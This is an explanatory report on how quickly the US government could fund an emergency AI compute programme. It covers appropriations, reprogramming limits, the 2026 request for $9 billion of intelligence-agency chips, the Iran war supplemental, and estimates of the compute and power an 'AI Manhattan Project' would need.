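# How quickly governments could fund an emergency AI programme

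## How governments commit money, and how large an emergency AI budget would be

Governments pay for large technical projects through budget procedures that treat the decision to spend, the legal power to spend and the payment itself as separate steps. The speed of these procedures now matters in practice for artificial intelligence. Companies build the most capable AI systems by running huge numbers of specialised chips in data centres for weeks or months, and more computing power ("compute") has so far tended to yield more capable systems. A government that thought itself dangerously behind a rival might want far more compute than private firms were already buying. How fast could it commit the money, and how much?

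Forecasts of very fast AI progress depend partly on how quickly governments could fund an emergency programme, because a state that suddenly multiplied its spending could bring compute sooner than the current trend implies. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, treated a "US National Project" of this kind as one of four broad directions the politics of advanced AI might take. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to end in catastrophe by default. They rated the national project as carrying a high risk of war and of humans losing control of the systems, and would much prefer an internationally agreed halt. Even readers who disagree with them need to know whether the money could come in time, because a national project that took four years to fund would do little to change a forecast for the next two.

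The idea also has official backing. Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to advise it on the security side of trade with China. All 12 members approved the commission's *2024 Report to Congress* that November. The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains. (The Manhattan Project was the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs.) The commissioners did not specify an amount.

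### From decision to delivery

If the president decided to buy $100 billion of AI chips after an alarming event abroad, the decision alone would not commit the US government to spending anything. The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under an appropriation, a law that lets an agency commit a stated sum for a stated purpose, so the White House would have to ask Congress for one. Congress could include the $100 billion in the regular annual budget, pass a supplemental appropriation (money outside the annual cycle, usually for an emergency), or use reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain fiscal bills by simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Officials can also shift money that Congress has already appropriated, but $100 billion is more than a tenth of annual defence spending, and few accounts have that much to spare.

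Suppose Congress passes a supplemental appropriation on 1 June. The responsible agency then has legal authority to commit the money, but before it gets any chips, its staff must decide what to buy, seek offers, negotiate and sign a contract. A signed contract is an obligation, a binding commitment to pay. The first large one, for $20 billion, might come on 1 August. The outlay, the actual cash payment, follows later, perhaps with a deposit in August and the rest as the chipmaker ships over the following year. Delivery comes last, and the chips can't be used until a building, cooling and electricity are ready for them.

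Two intervals make it possible to compare this emergency with others. *Time to authority* runs from the triggering event to the legal power to spend, here 92 days. *Time to contract* runs from the same event to the first large obligations, here 153 days. The agency and its suppliers account for the 61 days between the two, so a faster vote in the legislature would do little to shorten that period. Both measures depend on which event is taken as the trigger, and real emergencies seldom have as clear a starting point as this one.

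Headline figures for government contracts often give a spending ceiling rather than an obligation or an outlay. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) covers 1,743 federal contracts whose descriptions mention AI, dating from September 2023 to March 2026. The contracts had a potential value of $91.8 billion, nearly 99% of it at the Defense Department. Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion, about 8% of the total. Many federal contracts let an agency place orders up to the ceiling over several years, so a newspaper can accurately report a $10 billion contract when the government has committed almost none of the money.

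The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission seems to have had these later steps in mind, because both of its specific requests concern what happens after the vote. It wanted Congress to give the executive branch broad, funded authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted a "DX rating" for items that AI projects need. DX is the top federal priority rating for defence orders, and a supplier must fill a DX order before any lower-rated or ordinary commercial one.

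Governments can lend large sums on a small appropriation. The US budget records a federal loan at its expected cost to the taxpayer, not its face value. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), the Department of War, as the Pentagon is now called, asked for $20 billion to cover the expected cost of loans by the Office of Strategic Capital, its in-house lender, which has authority to lend up to $200 billion. If $20 billion is enough to support the full $200 billion, $100 billion of loans to data-centre builders would need about $10 billion from Congress. Such loans are a form of off-budget finance, which is public support that appears only partly, or not at all, as government spending. However, lending works only if somebody wants to borrow, and any losses appear years later.

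### What the government and private firms spend now

How much the US government spends on AI depends heavily on what one counts. For research, the narrowest category, the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) lists a request of $2.8 billion across federal agencies in fiscal 2026. That is down from the $3.3 billion that NITRD, the programme that coordinates this research, listed for fiscal 2025. The contracts that Denford and colleagues gathered add about $2.9 billion a year, assuming the $7.2 billion of obligations is spread evenly over two and a half years. The total is roughly $6 billion a year. This could be too high, because some research money probably appears in both counts, or too low, because a search for the words "artificial intelligence" misses classified contracts and those that describe the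 same work differently.

Including weapons makes the total much larger. According to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025), the Pentagon's first dedicated budget line for AI and autonomy was $13.4 billion, of which $9.4 billion was for aerial drones. Adding the whole line to the research request gives a broad baseline of about $16 billion. Most of this is for aircraft and boats, and very little would train a large AI model.

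Requests for fiscal 2027 are much larger. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported a Pentagon request of $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, including $46 billion for a multi-year "sovereign AI arsenal". Some of the new money would buy computing hardware outright, as DefenseScoop, which covers defence technology, quoted budget documents describing a first fleet of AI supercomputers in newly built data centres. DefenseScoop (2026) also reported a separate $53.6 billion for autonomy, drone platforms and logistics in contested areas, which should not be counted as compute spending. The civilian sums are small. Buntz (2026), in *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*, put the White House's proposal for AI supercomputers at $1.2 billion.

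None of these requests was an appropriation. The Department of War was counting on $350 billion of its $1.45 trillion coming as mandatory money, which Congress provides outside the yearly appropriations acts, through a reconciliation bill that had not yet passed. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* reports that the Pentagon sought all $4.2 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", one line of the AI request, through reconciliation. That line had no money in the regular budget to fall back on if reconciliation failed, and had received no funding in the previous two years.

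Private firms spend on a scale that makes all of this look small. In September 2026 the research firm Rhodium Group estimated US data-centre investment for the year at around $800 billion, in Rhodium Group's *Examining China’s AI Financing*; Chinese AI investment was less than a fifth of that. Most of the American money comes from four companies. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, expected capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips) by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft to exceed $720 billion in 2026, nearly three times the level of two years earlier. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up their third quarter and got more than $210 billion. At that pace the four firms spend the imaginary $100 billion about every six weeks. (The company totals don't map exactly onto Rhodium's figure, since Amazon's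 also covers its retail business and all four firms build abroad.)

So "ten times current AI spending" can mean two very different things. To compare them, we need the size of the economy. *By the Numbers* (2026), a set of projections from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), puts federal debt at $32.1 trillion, or 100.6% of gross domestic product (GDP), for fiscal 2026. That implies a GDP of about $31.9 trillion.

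| Demand on the US budget | Sum per year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Federal AI spending now, narrow count | $6 billion | 0.02% |
| Ten times the narrow count | $60 billion | 0.2% |
| The imaginary chip purchase, paid in one year | $100 billion | 0.3% |
| Ten times the broad count, drones included | $160 billion | 0.5% |
| Matching 2026 private data-centre investment | $800 billion | 2.5% |
| Ten times total national AI spending | $8 trillion | 25% |

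Ten times the federal AI budget, on the narrow count, is roughly the $58.5 billion the Pentagon has already requested, though most of that request is for an effort lasting several years. Congress might refuse to spend that much, but the country could afford it. Ten times all national AI spending would be $8 trillion a year. For 2026, CBO projected total federal revenue of $5.6 trillion and a discretionary budget, including defence, of $1.88 trillion. The United States has devoted a quarter or more of its output to a single public purpose only during the Second World War. A forecaster who writes that "the government" will multiply AI spending tenfold needs to specify whether the starting point is the federal AI budget or all national AI spending.

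Matching private investment dollar for dollar would cost $800 billion, about nine-tenths of the $885 billion in defence outlays that CBO projected for 2026. Borrowing all of it would increase the $1.85 trillion deficit by more than 40%, while borrowing for the $100 billion purchase would increase it by about 5%. A government's *fiscal capacity* is how much more it can spend or borrow before politics, law or lenders stop it. The $100 billion purchase is probably well within that limit for the United States. Whether $800 billion is also within it is harder to judge, because that depends on how far the extra borrowing would push up interest rates.

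### What a national project would buy

Levin and Maas tried to estimate the size of a state AI programme in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), before private spending reached these levels. They asked how anyone could tell when AGI was "a 'Manhattan Project' away". The Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme, they found, had each taken about 0.4% of US GDP at its peak, a share worth around $80 billion a year when they wrote. They defined a comparable AI effort, very roughly, as one with ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects, and thought it "effectively beyond the means of the private sector".

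That last judgment was reasonable in 2020, when no AI lab had even a few billion dollars a year and training GPT-3, OpenAI's most advanced language model at the time, had cost an estimated $12 million in compute. It no longer holds, because four companies together now spend about nine times the $80 billion that supposedly only a rich state could afford. The definition no longer works either. Amazon alone expects to spend about $220 billion in 2026, and a project just ten times that size would cost $2.2 trillion a year, more than all federal discretionary spending.

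Levin and Maas's argument about timing holds up better. They wrote that a scientific problem has a "surface area", meaning how readily it divides into parts that many people and machines can work on at once. In 1932 the US government could have put 40% of GDP into nuclear physics and probably still have had no bomb by 1935, because nobody knew which sub-problems to fund. By 1942 researchers did know, and more money sped up the work. Between 1983 and 1993 the Pentagon's research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year on something like AGI, and in their view it misjudged the timing. One sign they proposed watching for was a lab that suddenly sought and attracted vastly more funding, since that would suggest it had found productive uses for the money. The spending of 2026 meets that test many times over. Investors can be wrong, but the belief that more compute leads to progress is no longer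 confined to a few researchers.

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, turned the comparison into a quantity of computing. They wrote in July 2025 for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. They started from the same 0.4% of GDP for the Manhattan Project, by then worth $122 billion a year. For Apollo they counted everything that NASA spent at the programme's peak, which gave 0.8% of GDP, or $244 billion. (Levin and Maas's lower share for Apollo probably leaves out the rest of NASA.)

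Next they asked what $244 billion a year would buy over three years. Their unit was the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, and their reference chip was Nvidia's H100, which performs about 22 billion operations per second for each dollar of its price. They assumed that 80% of the money would go on hardware and that each year's chips would do 30% more work per dollar than the last year's. The training run would last 100 days, with the chips at 40% of their theoretical speed, using a less precise number format that doubles the rate:

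0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

They then checked this estimate against the number of chips likely to exist. By extending the trend in Nvidia's revenue, and the US share of it, they estimated American hardware spending at about $230 billion a year. By the end of 2027, that would amount to the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. Their headline figure, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, lies between the two estimates. It is around 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, and 500 times that of the largest training run known in mid-2025.

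The two sums in that calculation, $244 billion and $230 billion, are nearly the same, so an Apollo-sized budget would have roughly equalled what American firms were going to spend on AI hardware anyway. Much of the estimated gain therefore comes from pooling everyone's chips in one project. Berg and Ho said that consolidation alone would give the largest project four to five times more compute and bring scaling forward by about a year. A government could try to get that part of the gain by commandeering chips, which would take much less new money.

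They also tested whether the cluster could get enough electricity. They estimated that it would need 7.4 gigawatts, compared with an average of 5.7 for New York City, and judged this feasible because developers already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could speed up the work with the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it put its own orders first. But the 7.4 figure looks too low. A footnote shows that they multiplied the chips' power draw by the same 40% utilisation. In AI training, utilisation usually means the share of peak arithmetic speed, and a chip working at 40% of its peak speed can draw much more than 40% of its rated power. Without that factor, the estimate would be about 18.5 gigawatts, roughly twice the planned gas capacity. The real requirement is probably between 7.4 and 18.5 gigawatts.

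Berg and Ho acknowledged other possible problems. A national project might well begin during a war, for instance over Taiwan, and Nvidia might then be unable to supply the chips. A buyer on this scale would also drive up prices, which they did not allow for. Some work has to happen in sequence, however much money is available. Engineers do smaller training runs before a very large one to find out what breaks, and Berg and Ho suggested that this was part of the reason OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer than expected.

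They also assumed "ample investment and political support", because they were studying physical bottlenecks. That leaves open whether a legislature would vote $244 billion a year, how soon officials could sign contracts for it, and what lenders would charge. An estimate that the training run would finish by the end of 2027 depends quite heavily on all three. If legislators take a year to authorise the money and officials take another six months to sign contracts, 18 of the 30 months between July 2025 and the end of 2027 will pass before the first large order.

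Private spending has run well past the trend that Berg and Ho extended. Google put about 65% of its infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026 into servers and networking equipment, according to Fitzgerald. If the same share holds for the $800 billion that Rhodium estimated, American firms are buying about $520 billion of hardware this year, more than twice the $230 billion a year that Berg and Ho projected. At 2026 GDP, the Manhattan share comes to $128 billion and the Apollo share to $255 billion, about 16% and 32% of private data-centre investment. Either would be a very large public programme, but it would not double national spending on AI even if every dollar were additional.

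Public money could change who controls the country's compute fairly quickly, but adding to the total would take longer. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, much of it to secure infrastructure years ahead. A government with $100 billion to spend would find suppliers' order books full. A DX rating would give its orders priority, but most of the chips it received would be chips that other buyers had ordered, and new chip factories take years to build.

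The state's money might count for more if private funding faltered, and the companies are running short of cash. Rhodium Group found that free cash flow (what is left of earnings after investment) at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle fell from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026. In those six months they raised a net $163 billion in debt, against $90 billion in all of 2025. If lenders pulled back, a government that cared about AI might have to keep an existing build-out going, which is a different emergency from the one Levin and Maas or Berg and Ho had in mind. Replacing a quarter of this year's private investment would cost about $200 billion, or 0.6% of GDP.

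## The 2026 request for $9 billion of AI chips for US spy agencies

The US government faced a small version of this emergency in 2026. In May the New York Times, citing current and former officials, reported that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for advanced chips for the intelligence agencies (the story also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*). Congress still had to approve the funding. In the meantime the administration was "reprogramming" $800 million, or moving money that Congress had appropriated for other uses, so that the agencies could get some computing capacity sooner. A White House spokesman declined to discuss the shortage and complained of "selectively sourced, unverified claims", but did not dispute either figure.

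### The shortage on classified networks

Spy agencies' classified networks never connect to the public internet, so any model they use on secret material has to run on chips in separate, more heavily guarded facilities. Amazon Web Services provides most of this capacity. By spring 2026 its classified cloud was short of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell "superchips", which need liquid cooling and a lot of electricity. The newest versions of ChatGPT would not run without these chips, so the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA, which intercepts foreign communications) and other agencies had trouble testing or using models that ordinary customers already had.

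Anthropic had released its Mythos model in April to a small group of agencies, banks and other firms. Mythos also ran on the previous generation of chips, though less efficiently, so the NSA could use it despite the shortage. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain threat after a dispute over how the military could use its models, but Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, authorised the NSA to keep using Mythos.

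The agencies were short of chips partly because they had not set aside enough money in earlier years for facilities to house them. New models also needed more computing power than many experts had expected even a year or two before. Amazon seems to have anticipated some of the demand. In 2025 it announced a $50 billion programme to upgrade its government cloud, more than five times the sum the White House approved the following spring.

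The $9 billion request was about one and a half times the $6 billion a year that the federal government spent on AI by the narrow count, but only 1.1% of the roughly $800 billion that Rhodium Group estimated for American data-centre investment in 2026, or about four days' worth. The administration could move $800 million at once, which was 8.9% of the request and about what private investors spend on data centres in nine hours.

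Even if Congress had approved the full sum immediately, Amazon and the other providers would have needed a good deal of time to build suitable data centres for the chips, since they can't easily convert commercial sites to meet the stricter security rules.

### What happened to the request in Congress

The request is hard to follow after May because Congress votes most intelligence money in secret. The Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the country's 18 intelligence agencies, publishes a single total for the National Intelligence Program's yearly request, which was $81.9 billion for fiscal 2027. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the breakdown is in a classified annex that has the legal status of public law. If the total included the whole $9 billion, the chips made up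 11% of it. But the director published the total on 21 April, and the White House may have approved the chips later or spread the cost over several years.

The Senate committee approved its bill by 14 votes to 3 on 20 May. The unclassified summary has eleven sections on AI, covering matters such as labelling AI output that helps to choose targets, and none mentions buying chips. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved its own version on 20 July and announced that it was "significantly increasing funding" for the use of frontier (most capable) models. The bill's public text gave no amounts (Federal News Network, *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*, 2026). Both were authorisation bills, which set policy and approve spending levels. The money has to come from a separate appropriation, so even a large sum in the House bill's classified pages would not have let anyone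 sign a contract.

The money could also have been part of the supplemental request that the White House sent to Congress on 24 June, about a third of which was for the war with Iran. Its third-largest defence item was $12.1 billion for "other classified programs", according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Supplemental Budget Request* (2026). *War Costs Make Up a Third of the $87.6 Billion Supplemental Request* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, assumes that only about $1 billion of this was for the war and assigns the rest to classified acquisition programmes and other intelligence work. The remaining $11.1 billion is large enough to include the $9 billion for chips, but no public document connects the two.

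These documents date from May to early August, so they do not show whether Congress had provided the $9 billion by early December 2026. Later documents may not show this either, because the Senate bill would require agencies to use secure systems even for signing contracts and paying bills under the intelligence budget. Outsiders might therefore never learn the date of the first large order.

### How officials move money that Congress has already voted

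The $800 million didn't have to wait for a new appropriation. An appropriations act divides money among accounts, such as Navy operations or Air Force procurement, and the committees' explanatory documents divide each account among programmes. Moving money between programmes within an account is called reprogramming, while moving it between accounts is called a transfer, which officials may make only where a law allows it. People in Washington often call both "reprogramming", so the $800 million could have involved either.

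Suppose that in May the NSA needs $800 million for chips. More than half of the fiscal year has passed by then, and much of the budget is gone. Finance staff start by looking for uncommitted money to take from other programmes, such as one whose satellite is running late or whose contract came in below its estimate.

Next they need permission to move the money. The 2004 law that created the post of Director of National Intelligence let the director shift money within the National Intelligence Program to a higher-priority intelligence activity, with the approval of the White House budget office. Unless the department head agreed, the total taken from an agency in any year had to be less than $150 million and less than 5% of that agency's intelligence money. A director who had to collect $800 million without anyone's agreement would need to take it from at least six agencies. If the department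 heads agree, the limits don't apply, so a project with the president's backing can move much faster.

Much of the intelligence budget is part of the defence budget, where the defence secretary has a separate power to move money between accounts, up to a limit that Congress sets every year. The fiscal 2024 defence appropriations act set the limit at $6 billion. Transfers again needed the budget office's approval, and the money had to go to unforeseen military needs that had higher priority than the original use. It could not go to anything that Congress had already refused to fund.

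The secretary must then tell Congress. By long custom, though not by law, the Pentagon also waits for the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses to agree before it moves a large sum. If the money is for intelligence, it waits for the intelligence committees too. Small shifts within an account, typically below $10 million to $15 million, can go ahead without this approval. An administration can break the custom, as it did in March 2019, when the Pentagon moved $1 billion towards a wall on the Mexican border over the objections of House committees. The committees can retaliate by reducing the amount the Pentagon may transfer the next year, which gives officials a reason not to do this often.

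This is why the tools produce hundreds of millions of dollars, or a few billion at most. They only move existing money. In mid-2026 the administration asked Congress to let it move $4.3 billion within the defence budget, mostly for Army personnel and operations, according to CSIS. That is about 0.5% of a budget of around $850 billion. Larger moves would soon mean cancelling things that members of Congress had fought for. The Congressional Research Service counted $89.9 billion of classified programmes in the Pentagon's request for fiscal 2025. Even cancelling all of them and keeping the money would not cover the hypothetical $100 billion chip purchase. Hundreds of billions would need a new vote, or emergency powers and loans, which follow different rules.

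### Which account the money comes from

An appropriation covers only its stated purpose, so officials with money to spare may not be able to spend it on AI. The type of money they need depends on how the agency gets its computing power. An agency that buys its own servers would normally use procurement money, because the Pentagon treats equipment above a fairly low price ($350,000 in recent years) as an investment. If it rents the same capacity from Amazon, or pays for access to a model, it is usually buying a service and uses operations and maintenance money. A new building to house the servers is construction, which has its own accounts.

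These accounts also last for different lengths of time. Agencies generally have three years to commit procurement money but only one for operations and maintenance, so they have to secure funding for rented services again every year. Those services compete with fuel, repairs and training for the same money. The Pentagon has a dedicated software appropriation that avoids some of these divisions, but it is still a limited pilot.

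On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for rapid adoption of AI and stronger cyber defence across the government. Three days later he signed a national security memorandum that directed every national security agency to move faster on AI. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*, reported that the tasks it gave the FBI and the intelligence director's office included building "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, argued that these orders came without money. He wrote that military commands buy most of their AI software from operations and maintenance accounts, which the war had depleted. The head of the Navy had already said that training exercises and flying hours were being cut. The June supplemental would ease the general pressure,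 but it had no line for AI software. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no detail on what that would buy.

Adam Lackey's company, Onebrief, sells AI planning software to military commands, and he acknowledged that it would benefit from the spending he proposed. His account of the supplemental is still accurate, since the published list of defence items has no separate line for AI. He conceded that it was fair to ask whether one was necessary. Some of the classified $12.1 billion may have been for AI, and the Pentagon also had unspent money elsewhere. Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, complained that it had not fully spent "tens of billions of dollars in military investment" from the last round of appropriations, according to DefenseScoop's *Trump’s budget supplemental would secure billions for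 munitions, emerging defense tech* (2026). But investment money can't simply pay for a software subscription, so a department can have billions in one account and still be unable to renew a licence from another, which is roughly the situation Lackey described.

### What the NSA spends on testing models

In September 2026 the Washington Sun reported that the NSA was spending billions of dollars on testing AI models. Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) notes that the June executive order brought the agency into the classified benchmarking of new models. By August the agency had a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme, and its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, had told an audience in Maryland, "We want access to all the models" (Defense One, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

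If the Sun's figure of "billions" is right, the NSA was spending at least $2 billion, more than twice the $800 million, within months of the reports of a shortage. Congress might have approved part of the $9 billion by then. The agency might also have reprogrammed more money, or already had it in a classified account that covered this kind of work. If it already had the money, the executive could spend considerably more than $800 million on AI without a new vote. But the figure comes from a single newspaper story, and it could be a contract ceiling rather than money spent.

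Classified budgets may have room of this kind. In its July bill, the House Intelligence Committee complained that a "significant" amount of intelligence funding was missing from the budget documents that agencies send to Congress. According to Federal News Network, the committee also noted in the bill that only one part of the intelligence community had ever passed a clean audit, although the law has required audited accounts since 2014. Most of the money that Congress can't trace presumably pays for existing operations. Still, if the oversight committees can't see where all the money goes, outside estimates of how much the agencies could redirect to AI are likely to be poor.

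### How fast the government moved

The government looks quick if we count from the release of Mythos in April. Within two months, the White House had approved a $9 billion request and started to move $800 million, and the president's chief of staff had personally kept the NSA's access to Mythos open. People who expect governments to react quickly to AI can reasonably cite this case, because senior officials found some money within weeks of seeing a need.

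April was a late starting point, however. Nvidia had released its Blackwell chips and Amazon had announced its $50 billion upgrade in 2025. Agencies begin work on a budget more than a year before they can spend it, so to have the right data centres ready in spring 2026, they would have had to request the money around 2024, when few people expected to need it. The intelligence agencies also had more warning than most of the government, because the NSA had used AI in various forms for decades.

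For forecasts, the late start probably matters more than the quick reaction. The administration acted alone on about 9% of what it wanted, and the rest was still waiting for Congress when the story appeared. The purchase was also about as simple as an emergency purchase can be. Officials knew which chip they needed and already had a supplier for the data centres, and the sum was smaller than the annual budget of many federal departments. A $100 billion programme would have none of these advantages, and transfers on the scale that Congress allowed in fiscal 2024 would cover at most 6% of it.

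## How Congress handled the cost of the 2026 Iran war

The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 left the Pentagon tens of billions of dollars short. The White House eventually made an emergency request for $87.6 billion, about 0.3% of GDP and not far below the hypothetical $100 billion chip purchase. Congress argued about this request in public, unlike the spy agencies' chip request that year, which it handled in secret. The war is the most recent test of how fast Congress approves a sum of that size. By 7 December, it had approved no new money for the war.

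### From the first strikes to December

Officials and lawmakers at first discussed a figure of $200 billion, but the fighting cost much less. In May the Pentagon's acting comptroller told a House committee that the bill had reached $29 billion, which the department acknowledged was incomplete, and CSIS later estimated $34 billion to $42 billion (Lackey gives both figures). On 24 June, 116 days after the war began, the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion. The request was larger than the cost of the fighting because it also included money to rebuild munitions stocks and for purposes unrelated to Iran. ABC News' *White House asks Congress for $87.6B for Iran war* (2026) reported that $67 billion was for defence and that the rest included aid to farmers, help with an Ebola outbreak in Africa and restoration projects in Washington.

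The request came at a bad time. The day before, the Senate had for the first time approved a war powers resolution, a measure telling the president to stop a military action, according to WTOP's *Senate for first time approves a war powers resolution* (2026). Trump and a Republican senator had a shouting match over that vote hours before the request arrived.

On 22 July, day 144 of the war, the House adopted a $95 billion budget resolution by 216 votes to 214. A budget resolution sets how much congressional committees may spend in a later bill. It does not go to the president, and agencies cannot sign contracts based on it. The Senate still had to approve the framework, and House Republicans meant to draft the detailed bill later in the summer, according to Gulf News' *US House approves $95 billion budget plan with Iran war funding* (2026). Both chambers would then have to pass that bill.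 According to Ynetnews' *House Republicans pass $95 billion Iran war budget package* (2026), the plan included $60 billion for the Pentagon, $13 billion for other national security work, $12 billion for farmers and $10 billion for changes to voting law.

The Senate did not adopt it. In September Congress passed a stopgap that kept the government running until 11 December, and in November Republicans lost control of the next Congress. Some Republicans still hoped to pass a bill with as much as $350 billion for the military before Democrats took over in January. Party leaders had largely given up by late November, according to NBC News reporting relayed in Lynch's *Republicans finally surrender as their last hope flames out*. Ron Johnson, the Republican chair of the Senate Budget Committee, said Democrats were threatening to shut down the government if his party went ahead.

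That left a trade between the parties. Top Republicans were discussing limits on money for operations in Iran in exchange for tens of billions of dollars for the Pentagon, according to CNN reporting quoted in Political Wire's *Top Republicans Eye a Deal to Restrict Iran War Funding* (2026). The parties still had no deal on 7 December, four days before the stopgap ran out. Senate leaders wanted to pass the funding in one huge package with the annual defence policy bill and a five-year farm bill, while House leaders preferred a funding bill on its own, according to Rosenberg's *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (2026).

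The time to authority therefore has no final value yet. By 7 December it had reached 282 days. The administration took 116 days to make a request, and Congress had had the request for the remaining 166.

### Four routes through Congress

Congress can provide money in four ways. All of them need a simple majority in the House, but they differ in the Senate.

| Route | Senate votes needed | Usual time | Position on 7 December 2026 |
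|---|---|---|---|
| Regular yearly bills | 60 | Eight months on paper, from the president's February budget to 1 October; usually longer | Fiscal 2027 bills unfinished |
| Supplemental appropriation | 60 | From a week (2001) to six months (2023–24) after the request | Requested 24 June, not passed |
| Reconciliation | 51, or 50 plus the vice-president | From five weeks (2021) to four and a half months (2025) after the first budget vote | House resolution adopted 22 July, no bill |
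| Continuing resolution | 60 | Days, against a deadline; it then lasts weeks or months | In force until 11 December |

The 60 votes are needed because senators can block a final vote on a bill by refusing to end debate (a filibuster), and ending debate takes three-fifths of the chamber. Republicans had 53 seats in 2026, so they needed at least seven Democrats. The difficulty of winning them over was clear on 14 July, when 45 Democrats voted against taking up the annual defence policy bill, which usually passes easily. The motion fell at least ten votes short, based on the figures in the National Desk's *Senate Democrats block defense funding bill as Iran war escalates* (2026). Democrats were objecting to the war, in which fighting had resumed after an April ceasefire. Because the bill was an authorisation, passing it would not have released any money.

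The 12 regular appropriations bills suit an AI programme meant to last because they can start new programmes, approve multi-year contracts and provide money again the next year. But they are slow. Congress finished the fiscal 2026 bills for every department except Homeland Security on 3 February 2026, four months into the fiscal year and after a short shutdown, according to Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*. It did not finish the Homeland Security bill until 30 April. An agency that finds in March that it needs ten times as much compute would normally put the request into a budget that takes effect in October of the following year, about 19 months later.

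A supplemental appropriation has no fixed timetable, so its speed depends on how quickly the two parties agree. Congress approved $40 billion three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and President Bush signed it seven days after the attacks. President Biden requested $106 billion for Ukraine, Israel and other purposes in October 2023, and signed a $95 billion version 187 days later, after a long fight among House Republicans. A supplemental could pay for chips, buildings or a new AI agency, in any amount. But it needs 60 votes in the Senate, and a dispute over one item can delay an urgent one in the same request. If the June request's classified programmes included the spy agencies' $9 billion for chips, that money was held up for the rest of the year because there was no agreement about Iran.

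Reconciliation avoids the filibuster. Both chambers first adopt the same budget resolution, which instructs particular committees to write legislation that spends or saves stated amounts. That legislation then goes into a single bill, on which the Senate limits debate to 20 hours, so a simple majority is enough to pass it. Republicans used reconciliation in 2025 for a law that gave the Pentagon $150 billion, and again in 2026 to fund Homeland Security. Money provided this way can remain available for several years, which suits data centres.

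Under a Senate rule, though, senators can strike anything whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its purpose. Money for chips would survive a challenge, but a clause that moved government chip orders ahead of commercial ones might not, because its purpose is to change who gets the chips rather than to spend or raise money. Reconciliation also requires a party to keep nearly all its members united. The July resolution passed the House by two votes, and its prospects in the Senate were worse. Conservatives were unhappy that it did not offset its cost with spending cuts.

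The stopgap, or continuing resolution, is the easiest to pass because the alternative is a shutdown. It is also the least useful for anything new, because by default it keeps most programmes at their existing level and funds no new ones. In defence, it usually also bars higher production rates and new multiyear contracts, the kind the U.S.-China commission wanted for AI. Under a stopgap, an agency could keep renting the cloud capacity it rented last year, but it could not start building a supercomputer that Congress had never funded.

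Congress can grant exceptions, which officials call "anomalies". In late November the White House requested them for 22 Pentagon programmes, including $5 billion for Golden Dome, the president's planned missile shield, and more than $21 billion for two submarine programmes (Rosenberg, *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding*, 2026). Each exception has to be negotiated separately. In July the White House sought $1 billion in a stopgap for parts for a new class of battleship and met resistance from both parties (Roll Call, *Bipartisan headwinds buffet $1B ‘anomaly’ for Trump battleship*, 2026). It was still asking for battleship authority four months later. The administration wanted the next stopgap to run to 31 March. If it does, a new AI programme without an anomaly could not start in the first half of fiscal 2027.

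### Emergency money needs the president's agreement twice

After signing a bill that contains emergency money, the president may have to make a further decision before agencies can spend it. In some years Congress has set legal limits on its discretionary spending, and if it exceeds them the president must cancel money across a wide range of programmes. An appropriation effectively doesn't count towards the limits if both Congress and the president designate it as an emergency requirement. Congress does this in the text of the law, and the president does it afterwards by sending Congress a message.

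In the full-year funding law for fiscal 2025, Congress designated a list of accounts as emergencies but made none of the money available until the president designated all of it. On 24 March 2025 Trump designated only some of the accounts. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, concluded in *Application of the Antideficiency Act* (decision B-337988, 17 November 2026) that his message had released none of the money. GAO found that the Justice Department, the Department of Housing and Urban Development and NASA had therefore broken the Antideficiency Act, which forbids agencies to commit or spend money before it is legally available.

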